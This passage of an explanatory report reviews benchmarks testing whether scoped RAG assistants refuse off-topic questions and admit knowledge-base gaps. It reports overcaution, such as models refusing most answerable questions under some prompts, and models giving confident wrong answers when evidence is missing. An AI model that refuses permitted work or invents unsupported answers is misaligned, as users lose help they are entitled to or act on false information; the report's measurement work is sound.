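One defence is a scope classifier that receives only the latest question, so earlier answers cannot influence it. But it would have trouble with a follow-up such as "And what if I'm a lodger?", which makes sense only with the question before it. A developer can test for both problems with short scripted conversations, some that stray from the subject and some that stay on it.

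### Reminding the model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues suspected that the user's question, which comes just before the reply, weakens the effect of the system prompt, so they tried adding a short text after the question. One version told the model to go back to its system prompt and decide whether to answer. Another told it to restate the question as briefly as possible and then decide. The table gives the percentage of in-domain questions accepted, followed by the percentage of undisguised out-of-domain questions refused, all in English.

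| Model | No added text | Return to system prompt | Restate question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.2 / 99.3 | 98.4 / 98.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 / 69.7 | 98.3 / 98.4 | 91.4 / 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 / 98.9 | 56.6 / 100 | 81.9 / 100 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 / 94.2 | 37.1 / 97.4 | 92.7 / 63.8 |

The reminder to return to the system prompt raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and its score from 53.9 to 95.0. GPT-5 had little room to improve on undisguised questions, but either text raised its refusals of disguised ones from 63% to about 74%.

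For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder would do much more harm than good in ordinary use. If 900 of every 1,000 questions are again in-domain, the reminder would add about one correct refusal of an undisguised out-of-domain question and about 361 wrong refusals. With Llama-3.3 70B, it would add about 29 correct refusals and 12 wrong ones. The effect can also depend on the language. With the reminder, Mistral 24B accepted slightly more in-domain questions in English, but its acceptance rate for these questions fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

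Asking for a restatement had the opposite effect on Gemma-3 27B, which then accepted more questions of both kinds. It's unclear how much of any gain came from the reminder, because both texts also required the model to begin its reply with "yes" or "no", and committing to a decision might help on its own. A test with only the yes-or-no requirement would have separated the two effects.

The content of the system prompt also matters. The prompts have eight sections, and the team tested models with the first section alone, then the first two, and so on. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of undisguised questions with only the opening description of the assistant. Adding the main role and the allowed behaviours made almost no difference, but adding the forbidden behaviours raised the rate to 33%. The section on resisting manipulation, which also includes an instruction to stay strictly within scope, raised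 it to 73%, and the fallback reply raised it to 85%. Adding the sample answers and closing summary lowered it to 71%.

The paper attributes this mainly to the prompt's length, but if length were the cause, the model should not have done worse when the prompt grew longer at the end. It seems more likely that the model needed an explicit instruction to refuse and a ready-made reply. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 30B also improved by more than 20 points when the team added the section on manipulation. Since the team always added the sections in the same order, the experiment can't show how well any of them would work alone. Some models also accepted fewer in-domain questions with the fuller instructions. Mistral 24B accepted 91% with the opening description and 72% with the whole prompt.

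The team also tried training two models on 2,000 examples of in-domain and out-of-domain questions, where each out-of-domain question was answered with a standard refusal. This made both models worse at refusing undisguised out-of-domain questions. Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 54%, and Qwen-3 4B's fell from 60% to 3%. The paper doesn't really explain such a large failure. Training a separate classifier on similar examples has worked much better, as in the Singapore government's guardrail.

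### Requests closer to the assistant's subject

People are less likely to put an exam question to an HR assistant than to ask a shop's chatbot for code, which several retail chatbots have written, or to ask for something that sounds like part of the assistant's job. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives a small example, in which a drug-discovery assistant received ten out-of-scope requests, including one to design a metal-organic framework, a porous material built from metals and carbon-based molecules. The assistant seldom recognised that the type of molecule was outside its scope.

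The assistants in OffTopicEval are also artificial because the researchers wrote all the policies themselves, to a common plan and with unusually thorough instructions. A developer who writes only a paragraph of instructions may get results closer to Llama's 18%. The assistants were given no retrieved passages, which could make a model more likely to answer, or less likely by reminding it of its subject.

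The test also counts only whether the model refused, so any answer to a chemistry question is a failure, whether correct or false. This is defensible if the aim is to check whether the model follows its instructions, and it matches Zhou's standard for regulated software. But the refusal rate does not measure how much harm the model's answers would do, which depends partly on whether they are correct.

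Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, tested requests much closer to the assistant's subject. They invented eight organisations, each with lists of permitted and prohibited behaviour. The healthcare assistant was allowed to give clinic locations and explain how to book an appointment, but not to diagnose a condition or adjust a dose. GPT-5 properly answered 99.8% of the plainly worded permitted requests. It properly refused only 13% of the plainly worded prohibited ones, and in healthcare it refused one of 60.

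The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast with GPT-5's 98% refusal rate for exam questions. A reply to a prohibited request passes only if it explicitly refuses. If a patient asks for a diagnosis and the assistant gives general information and recommends a doctor without diagnosing anything, the reply is likely to fail. The ranking of the models also suggests that the test measures something other than general ability to follow instructions. Gemma-3 27B had the highest refusal rate for these requests, at 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 27%, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven models in the main results.

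Even with some allowance for the scoring, a model that declines questions about another field may still answer prohibited questions within its own. If the tenancy developer forbids the assistant to draft documents, they should therefore test it with requests for letters and notices as well as questions about ibuprofen.

### Results from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published OffTopicEval results for the models of 2026. The closest later test is in *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote policies for 30 invented companies and generated 900 requests that each involved several rules. For every request, they listed what the reply had to include and what it had to avoid. An assistant can therefore pass by answering one part of a request and declining another, which neither of the earlier tests allows.

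When the team split the requests so that only one rule applied at a time, the five models tested this way made errors in 2–4% of cases. This is far better than GPT-5's result in *Compass*, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from fairer scoring. The one-rule requests also included permitted ones, which models usually handle well.

The combined requests were much harder. GPT-5.5 got 16% of them wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 27%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst of the nine models, at 49%. Some of these requests had a permitted part and a prohibited part, like the parent's question about mould and an inhaler dose. GPT-5.5 got 13% of those wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 21%.

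The team designed the requests to expose errors, so these rates don't estimate how often a live assistant fails. Two models used for comparison made errors in 32% of cases with the team's method, but in only 4% when a language model wrote the test requests from the policies without it. The judge model that graded the replies missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample, so the true error rates on these 900 requests are probably higher. Requests that involve several rules made up 48% of 1,000 real exchanges that the team had people label, and the chatbots got them wrong about three times as often as simpler requests. The team also put 30 combined requests to each of three live city-government chatbots, which got 44 of the 90 wrong.

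The leading models probably still refuse almost all undisguised questions from outside their domain, since their predecessors already refused at least 95% in 2025. Small models may have improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised most of the outside requests in the test by Rodrigues and Vas, though its task was to sort requests, not answer them. The older open-weight models have not changed, and an organisation that downloaded Llama-3.1 8B could still be running it.

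The effects of reasoning, earlier questions and reminders are harder to predict for newer models, because they varied widely even between models of the same generation. A reminder that helped Llama-3.3 70B made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of the questions it was meant to answer. A developer who changes models has to repeat the test with the new model's settings and include enough in-domain questions to detect whether it refuses them.

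## What happens when the subject is right but the knowledge base lacks the answer?

The question about late payments and eviction is a knowledge-base gap, so the tenancy assistant should tell the tenant that it doesn't have the answer. Models recognise such gaps less reliably than undisguised questions from another field, which the leading models nearly always decline. In tests of knowledge-base gaps, models properly handle between 7% and 97% of questions, depending on the model, the prompt and how the testers made the gap.

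### Relevant passages without the answer

A similarity cut-off can miss a gap in the knowledge base, because the search may find a passage that closely matches the question but doesn't answer it. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected 2,000 news articles and had a language model list the main claims in each one. They then blanked out a third of the claims and had the model guess them. After several rounds, many of the guesses no longer matched the article. The team discarded the guesses that the article supported and had the model turn the rest into questions. For example, an article about injured American football players led to a question about why a team had picked one of them in 2020, which the article doesn't discuss.

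The team then used each question to search all 2,000 articles. Depending on the search method, the article the question was based on came first 46–56% of the time and was in the top ten 75–85% of the time. So for about half of these unanswerable questions, the best match was on the right subject but lacked the answer. A cut-off high enough to reject such a match would probably reject many answerable questions too.

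The model must then recognize from the passage that the answer is missing. Six models received an article and an unanswerable question about it. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 pointed out the problem 14% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71% of the time. Llama reached 92% with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. The paper attributes the gain to the reasoning, but that prompt, unlike the basic one, also told the model to state explicitly when the document could not answer the question, so either change could have produced the gain. The paper also doesn't report how many answerable questions the models refused under each prompt.

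Another of the team's experiments suggests that a model's internal activity often contains the information needed to detect a gap, even when its reply does not reflect that information. The team trained small classifiers on the internal activity of three models while the models processed a document and a question. The classifiers identified unanswerable questions more accurately than the models did when asked directly. Developers can use this method only with models whose internal activity they can access.

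### Deleting a fact and asking about it

To test for gaps, a developer needs in-domain questions that the knowledge base definitely can't answer. Writing them by hand is slow, because someone has to check each one against all the documents. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, work in the other direction. They start with a question that the knowledge base can answer and then remove the answer. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which also developed the topic guardrail, has released the method as a free software library called KnowOrNot. It has five steps:

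1. The software splits the documents into sentences, and a language model rewrites each sentence as one or more facts that make sense on their own. An example might be "A landlord must give 24 hours' written notice before entering to make repairs."
2. A language model writes one question for each fact, along with the correct answer, using nothing but that fact.
3. Two filters remove near-duplicates. One drops questions whose keywords are too common in the set. The other compares embeddings and keeps a question only if it is far enough from all those already kept.
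4. The software deletes one question and its answer from the set. What remains serves as the knowledge base.
5. The model under test receives the deleted question, with material from the remaining set. It should refuse. The software then restores the deleted pair and moves on to the next one.

Leave-one-out testing deletes the answer to a question from the knowledge base, then asks the model that question. Nobody has to write answers or decide whether each question is answerable. If the model does reply, a judge model can compare its reply with the deleted answer.

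The method assumes that no remaining fact gives the answer. If Fᵢ is the fact behind question i and Aᵢ is the right answer, the paper states the assumption as

P(Aᵢ | Fᵢ) ≈ 1

P(Aᵢ | Fⱼ) ≈ 0 for every other fact Fⱼ

In words, the model will almost certainly answer correctly if it has the right fact, and almost certainly won't if it has any single other fact instead. The paper concludes that the model can't answer correctly once the right fact is gone. This doesn't follow, because the second condition considers the other facts only one at a time. Suppose a tester deletes the 2025 limit on rent increases, but the knowledge base still contains the 2024 limit and the fact that it didn't change the following year. A model that combines these two facts answers correctly, but the test counts its reply as a failure to refuse. Even the strictest prompt in the study allows the model to combine related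 facts.

The filters can also miss a single fact that answers the question. A long answer about repairs might mention the notice period in passing and still look quite different from a question about notice. This is a particular risk with pages of frequently asked questions, where one answer often covers several points. The team took two of its four sets directly from such pages, skipping the first two steps. One of these sets was so repetitive that the team had to use a stricter filter.

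A developer can look for these leaks by reading the replies the judge model marked as correct and checking whether the remaining material supports them. In a graph of linked facts, deleting one link may not remove the answer, since the graph may also store the same relationship in the other direction.

### What GPT-4o did with the gaps

Foo and colleagues used the method to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore. They tested GPT-4o with several prompts. The basic prompt asked it to cite a fact or write "no citation", but didn't forbid answers from its training. The strict prompt told it to rely only on the material supplied and to reply "I don't know" if the material didn't contain a clear answer. The model received either no material, all the remaining questions and answers, or the five of them closest to the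 question. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two sets of percentages.

| Prompt | Material supplied | Refused | Answers at least partly correct | Mostly wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8 | 24.0 | 75 |
| Basic | All remaining | 26.6 | 26.3 | 54 |
| Basic | Closest five | 40.2 | 29.8 | 42 |
| Strict | All remaining | 49.2 | 25.0 | 38 |
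| Strict | Closest five | 60.7 | 33.1 | 26 |

The rise from 1.8% to 60.7% came from two changes. Supplying five related items with the basic prompt raised the refusal rate by 38 points, perhaps because the material clearly lacked the answer. Switching to the strict prompt added another 21 points. Supplying everything that remained in the knowledge base worked less well than supplying only the five closest items. A third prompt, which presented the material as one person's opinions, produced refusal rates of 32–38% with either set of material.

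Even the best setting left many wrong answers. GPT-4o answered 39.3% of the questions, and 66.9% of those answers were mostly wrong:

0.393 × 0.669 ≈ 0.26

Even with strict instructions to admit ignorance, the model gave a mostly wrong answer to 87 of the 331 questions, or about 26%. Across all settings, including a more elaborate search method, only 23–33% of the answers were at least partly correct.

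Leaked facts can't account for much of this. In the best setting, GPT-4o gave 43 answers that were at least partly correct. If all 43 came from leaked facts, the other 288 questions would be the true gaps, and GPT-4o would have refused 70% of those, compared with 61% of all the questions. The 87 mostly wrong answers would remain. Many of the 43 probably came from training, since the model gave 78 answers of that quality when it had no material.

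Under the grading instructions, however, an answer counts as "mostly wrong" if it contains a factual error or leaves out something that would change what the user does, such as a deadline or an eligibility condition. Some of the 87 answers may therefore be accurate but incomplete.

Missing conditions may also help explain why checking answers afterwards worked poorly. A deployed assistant has no stored answer to compare its reply with, so the team tried using a version of Gemini that could search the web as a checker. It passed 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual, called 20% uncertain and rejected only 21%, though its rejections were nearly always correct. A web search can confirm that each statement in an answer is true without revealing that an important condition is missing. About two-thirds of the answers the checker passed were mostly wrong, so relying on it would serve users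 badly.

The results for individual subjects are much less certain. In the best setting overall, GPT-4o refused 84% of the driving questions and 51% of the pension questions. The paper suggests that the model needs more context for subjects that are either simple and general or complex and specialised. But the health insurance set had only 29 questions, so one reply changes its refusal rate by more than three points. The paper also reports that up to 50% of the model's health insurance answers were correct, which is four out of eight.

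Another limitation of PolicyBench is that it reports results only after the facts were removed, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect refusal rate. A developer can easily avoid this by asking each question twice, once with its fact in the knowledge base and once without it. This would show whether the model's decision depends on the evidence, since a good system answers only when the fact is present.

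### When something else is wrong with the question

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) included both kinds of question in *RefusalBench*. They chose questions that leading models could answer from the documents supplied, then had language models alter the question or the documents. Some alterations removed a necessary fact. Others introduced an ambiguity, a contradiction or a false premise, or changed the question so that it called for more detail than the documents gave or for an opinion that facts couldn't settle. They wrote 176 recipes for these alterations at three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent model should still answer, and at the other two it should refuse. Four language models had to approve every altered case. A human expert then checked a sample and accepted 93% of the cases with one document and 88% of those with several.

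The test covered more than 30 models. Each model had to either answer or choose a code giving the reason for refusing, and a refusal counted only if the reason was right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, but its score fell to 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%.

These scores understate how often the models refused, because a refusal that gives the wrong reason gets no credit. When a question asked for too much detail, for example, the models tended to respond that information was missing, which would satisfy most users. Cases where a fact really was missing are more relevant to gaps in a knowledge base. On average, the models answered anyway in 11.5% of these cases with one document and 56.9% with several.

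A model given several documents has more related material to build an answer from. The missing fact may also have survived in another document, as it can in leave-one-out testing. But the human expert rejected only 12% of the sampled cases with several documents, so faulty cases are unlikely to explain most of the increase. The increase matters because RAG systems usually supply several passages.

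GPT-4o's results show why a test needs answerable questions. With one document, it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other.

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improves refusal. The larger Llama model refused correctly about three times as often as the smaller one, and the rate for OLMo, another family of open models, rose from 5% to 19% with size. Only the Qwen models stayed below 17% at every size. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer raised its score by less than one point.

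*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a tool that generates six kinds of unanswerable request for any knowledge base. The table gives an example of each kind for the tenancy assistant. It also gives the range of acceptable replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro when tested on two collections of Wikipedia text.

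| Kind of request | Example | Acceptable replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?" | 17–70 |
| False assumption | "When did the Act abolish eviction?" | 73–94 |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46–83 |
| Unsupported format | "Show me a photo of a valid notice." | 16–90 |
| Harmful | "How do I scare a tenant into leaving?" | 52–94 |
| Out-of-database | "How many late payments lead to eviction?" | 77–97 |

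Only the last kind is a knowledge-base gap. The right reply also depends on the kind of request. If a tenant asks "Is a pet allowed?", the assistant can ask which building they mean, and that reply passes the test. If someone asks a text-only assistant for a photo, it has to explain that it can't supply one.

To create the out-of-database requests, the tool takes key phrases from the knowledge base, finds recent news about them and has a language model write questions from the news. It then searches the knowledge base with each question and discards any that a retrieved passage answers. The models did well on the remaining questions, possibly because a news story is often about something the knowledge base doesn't discuss. In leave-one-out testing, by contrast, the knowledge base still contains other facts from the same documents as the missing one.

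UAEval4RAG also compared a default prompt with two prompts that gave more instructions about refusing. These are the results for GPT-4o, and the figures for acceptable replies cover all six kinds of request.

| Prompt | Easier questions answered correctly | Acceptable replies | Harder questions answered correctly | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
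| First alternative | 88.4 | 84.3 | 44.0 | 85.8 |
| Second alternative | 74.8 | 83.0 | 16.0 | 88.0 |

The first alternative was clearly worth using. It greatly increased acceptable replies on both collections and reduced correct answers by at most five points. The second handled unanswerable requests hardly better than the first, but on the harder collection, where answers require combining several facts, it cut correct answers from 49% to 16%. Testing only the unanswerable requests in that collection would have led a developer to choose the second alternative, which was the worst prompt.

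### Questions with part of the answer missing

Real questions often need several pieces of information, and the knowledge base may contain only some of them. A tenant might ask whether the tribunal is likely to evict someone who has paid late four times but has since cleared the debt. The Act sets out the grounds for eviction, but the tribunal's decisions show how it usually applies them. A good reply would explain the grounds and admit that the knowledge base doesn't include those decisions.

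In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generate such questions, which they call CRUMQs. They extract topics from a document collection and gather recent news and scientific articles on each one. They then give a language model two to six passages, at least one of them from outside the collection, and have it write questions that require combining them. A question should be fully unanswerable from the collection if all its passages come from outside, and partly answerable if some come from within.

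Two checks follow. The first searches the collection and drops the question if any of the top ten passages answers it. The second has a language model work through the question with all the necessary passages, to confirm that the question has a correct answer and requires several steps. "Uncheatable" in the title refers to the need for several steps, since a model can often use a shortcut to answer a supposedly multi-step question.

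The team generated 3,048 questions from two large collections and used them to test RAG systems that included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 23–28% of the replies were acceptable, compared with 28–67% on out-of-database questions that UAEval4RAG generated from the same collections. Questions that required more steps produced fewer acceptable replies.

Despite the low scores, some of the other replies were correct. The three models correctly answered 12–19% of the CRUMQs and 26–39% of the UAEval4RAG questions, though the collections supposedly lacked the answers. The CRUMQs paper attributes this to knowledge from training. Some answers might also have been in passages ranked below the top ten, since nobody searched the whole collection by hand. The paper doesn't report fully and partly unanswerable questions separately, so it's unclear how well the models handled the partly unanswerable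 ones, which are probably more common in practice.

### Graph-based search

Organising the knowledge base as a graph might make a gap easier to notice. In graph-based RAG, a language model picks out the people, places and other things that the documents mention, links them and summarises groups of related items. The model that answers the question then reads material from the graph instead of the original passages.

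*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with ordinary RAG. It uses the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which includes questions that none of the supplied documents answer. The baseline gave the model the documents as plain text. Four other set-ups, with different prompts, first turned the same documents into a graph.

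Three of the four set-ups refused less often than the baseline. With the default prompt of the GraphRAG software, GPT-4o mini refused only 12.7% of the questions. The fourth set-up's prompt told the model to use only the supplied material and to refuse if that was insufficient. It refused 42.7% of the questions with GPT-4o mini and 33% with GPT-3.5.

One of the unsuccessful set-ups used the baseline's prompt, with small changes to suit the graph. Comparing it with the baseline is the fairest test, and the result suggests that the graph itself made refusals less likely. Perhaps a tidy summary of irrelevant documents looks more like an answer than the documents do. The better result may be due mainly to its prompt, but the team didn't try that prompt without a graph.

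Both models are old. The experiment also doesn't apply to a structured knowledge base that the system searches with formal queries. The software built a new graph from a few documents for each question, so the model always had something to read.

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-4o took part in four of these tests, so differences between models can't explain the spread in its results.

| Test | What counted as success | GPT-4o's result (%) |
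|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench, one document | Any refusal | 96 |
| UAEval4RAG, out-of-database requests | Acceptable reply | 81–85 |
| PolicyBench, strict prompt, closest five | Any refusal | 61 |
| CRUMQs | Acceptable reply | 24 |

The prompt accounts for some of this. RefusalBench listed refusal as an option, along with possible reasons for it, which may have encouraged GPT-4o to refuse so many answerable questions as well. The amount of missing information also differed. A question about a recent news event may have little support in an old collection, while one that needs four facts may have support for three of them. The RefusalBench figure also covers every kind of flaw, including contradictions visible in the text.

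*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test based on real company questions, reports some of the lowest figures. The questions are in Chinese and come from the records of working systems in fields such as energy, medicine and law. The team added about eight detailed requirements to each question, on matters such as format, tone and citations. In 227 cases, the documents were on the right topic but didn't contain enough evidence for an answer. Only 12 of these gaps occurred naturally, and the team constructed the rest.

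Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the most gaps (42.7%) and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters recognised the fewest (6.6%). GPT-4.1 recognised about 10%. The long instructions may have contributed to these low rates, since requirements for a table, a formal style and three citations could each push a model towards giving an answer. Miao and colleagues didn't test the same questions without the extra requirements, so the size of this effect is unknown.

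EnterpriseRAG compared cases with and without explicit rules for handling evidence, and only two of the 13 models were significantly better at recognising gaps when they had such rules. This seems to conflict with the large effect of prompts in PolicyBench and UAEval4RAG, but it is weak evidence that a clear instruction to refuse doesn't help. The rules could concern citations or conflicting sources instead of missing information, and the cases with and without them contained different questions.

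The studies also found different effects from reasoning. In EnterpriseRAG, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model recognised gaps 18 percentage points more often than the standard version, while in RefusalBench, extra reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4. The two Qwen3 versions are separate releases, so differences in training may explain the gain. The RefusalBench comparison changed only how long one model could reason, so it is a better test of reasoning, though only for that model.

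### Whether newer models do better

The evidence that newer models do better is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in any of these tests, had the best result in EnterpriseRAG but still missed more than half the gaps. On CRUMQs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at most a few points better than GPT-4o, though both are much more capable overall. A more capable model may be better at noticing that evidence is missing, but it also knows more from training and can write a more convincing answer without the evidence.

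None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. In the closest test, by Lin and colleagues, even the best model missed about half the flaws in database questions when given ordinary instructions, but only some of those flaws were missing information. A developer can measure how often a current model refuses when the answer is missing by deleting facts from the assistant's own knowledge base, provided that someone checks for leaks and also asks the questions with the facts in place.

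## If the system answers anyway, is the answer correct?

Most of the refusal tests described so far count any answer to a medical question as a failure. But a tenant who asks a tenancy assistant about ibuprofen may act on the answer, so a tester also needs to check whether it is correct. The table shows the kinds of reply a tester might have to classify when someone asks for the daily limit for ibuprofen, which is usually 1,200 mg for an adult taking it without a prescription.

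| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can only help with tenancy law. Please ask a pharmacist." |
| Correct answer | "For an adult without a prescription, 1,200 mg." |
| Wrong answer | "4,000 mg." |
| Partial answer | "Take no more than 400 mg at a time." |
| Hedged answer | "I only cover tenancy law, but I believe it's 4,000 mg." |

A refusal rate doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose two systems each receive 100 medical questions. System A refuses 90 and gets the other 10 wrong, while System B answers all 100 and gets 5 wrong. System A has the higher refusal rate but gives twice as many wrong answers.

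| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 0 |
| Correct | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 |

A developer who looked only at the refusal rate would choose System A, which gave twice as many wrong answers and no correct ones. Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead, since a system that refused 99 questions and answered one correctly would score 100%. Reporting each kind of result as a share of all the questions is safer.

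### The cost of a wrong answer

To compare systems with a single number, a tester has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. A simple rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −c for a wrong answer. If the chance that an answer is right is p, the average score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

Refusing scores 0, so answering pays only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0

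p(1 + c) > c

p > c / (1 + c)

If one wrong answer does as much harm as four correct answers do good, c is 4 and the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.8. If wrong answers do no harm, any guess is worth making. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *ERA* that ordinary training similarly rewards a model for guessing over admitting that it is unsure.

With c = 4, System A scores −40 and System B scores 75. System B does better than System A whatever the value of c, but its score is 95 − 5c, so once c exceeds 19 it does worse than a system that refuses every question and scores 0. A developer could reasonably set c that high for questions about drug doses.

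The threshold applies to each question separately, so a system with high average accuracy can still give answers it should have withheld. Suppose System B is always right on 80 of the questions and right 75% of the time on the other 20. Refusing those 20 would lose it 15 correct answers and avoid 5 wrong ones, raising its score from 75 to 80.

To do that, the system needs an estimate of p. Joren and colleagues estimated it from the model's own confidence in its answer and another model's judgment of whether the retrieved passages were sufficient. When the system refused the questions with the lowest estimates, the share of correct answers among those it gave rose by 2–10%. When a legal assistant receives a medical question, though, the passages are never sufficient, so the system can use only the model's confidence to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

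### An experiment on the effect of deployment

A legal assistant that gives a wrong medical answer may be using a model that would have got the question wrong anyway. Its instructions or its knowledge base may also have made the answer worse. To tell these apart, a tester can put the same medical questions to the same model under three conditions:

1. The bare model receives only the question.
2. The model receives the question and the legal assistant's scope instructions.
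3. The model receives the question and whatever passages the search returns from the legal knowledge base, but no scope instructions.

Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the instructions, and comparing the first and third shows the effect of the legal passages. A fourth condition with both is worth adding, because users will encounter both together and their combined effect may differ from the sum of the two. The tester should keep the model version and settings fixed and ask each question several times, since replies vary.

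Accuracy with and without scope instructions has to be compared on the same questions. Suppose the bare model gets 90 of 100 questions right. With scope instructions, it refuses 80 and gets 15 of the other 20 right. If the bare model also got 15 of those 20 right, the instructions made the model refuse more but didn't lower its accuracy on the questions it still answered. The score fell from 90% to 75% because those questions were harder.

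Nobody seems to have published this experiment with medical questions and a legal assistant. The closest result for a complete system comes from Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues. Their raters found replies to hostile 4chan messages about as correct as replies to ordinary COVID-19 questions. But the messages were aimed at a vaccine chatbot, so they were much closer to its subject than a drug question is to tenancy law. The team also didn't compare the system with a bare model. Other studies have tested something close to each condition separately.

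### Instructions and roles

The closest test of the second condition assigned models a job that didn't suit the questions. In *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, Kang, Yu and Kim (2025) told GPT-3.5 that it was an artist and then asked it college-level science questions. Its accuracy fell sharply, but refusals lower accuracy just as wrong answers do, so the table separates the two. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of correct answers and refusals, assuming the model never refused when it had no role.

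| Subject | No role: correct | No role: wrong | Artist: correct | Artist: refused | Artist: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73.6 | 26.4 | 58.6 | 16.7 | 24.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.7 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 39.7 | 22.6 |
| Physics | 54.3 | 45.8 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 31.4 |

The "artist" gave fewer correct answers but also fewer wrong ones. Among the questions it answered, its accuracy was slightly lower than before in biology (70%), lower in physics (47%) and higher in chemistry (63%). So the role mostly made the model refuse, and there's no clear sign that it made the remaining answers worse. Llama-3-8B, given the same role, refused at most 2.6% of the questions. Its accuracy fell by about four points in physics and did not fall in the other two subjects.

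Both models are old, and the instructions told them to match the artist's knowledge and abilities, which encourages them to feign ignorance. A scope instruction normally tells a model what to decline, without asking it to feign ignorance.

Even a suitable role can reduce accuracy a little. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that describing the model as an expert lowered its score on MMLU, the exam set that OffTopicEval also used, from 71.6% to 68.0%. A longer description lowered it to 66.3%. They suggest that following instructions interferes with recalling facts, though they didn't test that explanation directly. The effect may be weaker in leading models, since the models they name include small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But it may be stronger in a real assistant, whose system prompt is usually much longer than a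 role description.

Details that users give about themselves can also change the reply. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models often replied that they did not know facts that they had stated when the question included no personal details. One model declined a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease that it had previously answered correctly, apparently because it treated the question as a request for medical advice. A reply of "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the answer. Testers should also include some questions written as tenants would write them, with details such as a landlord or a damp flat, because a bare exam question may get a different reply.

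### Irrelevant passages

In the third condition, the model has to ignore passages about tenancy and answer from its training. Shin and colleagues sort questions into four cases by whether the model already knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. They ask each question several times without passages, and count the model as knowing the answer if its share of correct answers exceeds a set level. A medical question put to a legal assistant always falls into one of the two cases where the passages don't contain the answer.

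Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to ignore bad passages and to refuse when they had no answer. When the passages lacked an answer that the model had already learned, Qwen answered correctly 61% of the time and Llama 50%. With an earlier training method, they scored 38% and 51%. The results don't show how many of the failures were refusals rather than wrong answers, and that difference matters a lot to a user. Both models are also small, and their passages came from searching Wikipedia for the question itself. A provision on rent increases retrieved for a medical question would look much less like an answer, so it may be easier for a model to ignore.

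Two medical studies also link irrelevant text to errors. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added irrelevant statements to medical exam questions, and models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose more accuracy. However, a model has more reason to treat text in the question as relevant than text in a retrieved passage. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), replies that cited irrelevant passages tended to be less factual. This doesn't prove that the passages caused the errors, since a difficult question could lead to both a poor search and a poor answer.

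Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested current models in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They took questions with known answers, deleted every passage containing the answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and let each model search the rest, so any correct answer had to come from the model's training. They ran the test with an ordinary search tool, and again with an instruction to answer "unknown" if there was no supporting evidence. These are the percentages for 257 questions that people had typed into Google.

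| Model | Instruction | Refused | Correct from memory | Wrong or hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 15.6 | 14.8 | 50.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 24.9 | 9.7 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 0.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 11.3 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.4 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 21.4 | 22.2 | 50.6 |

The rows don't add up to 100 because some runs ended without an answer. Without the instruction, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost never refused, and they were wrong at least as often as they were right. Across all models, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from one of the irrelevant passages, so the passages probably caused some of the errors.

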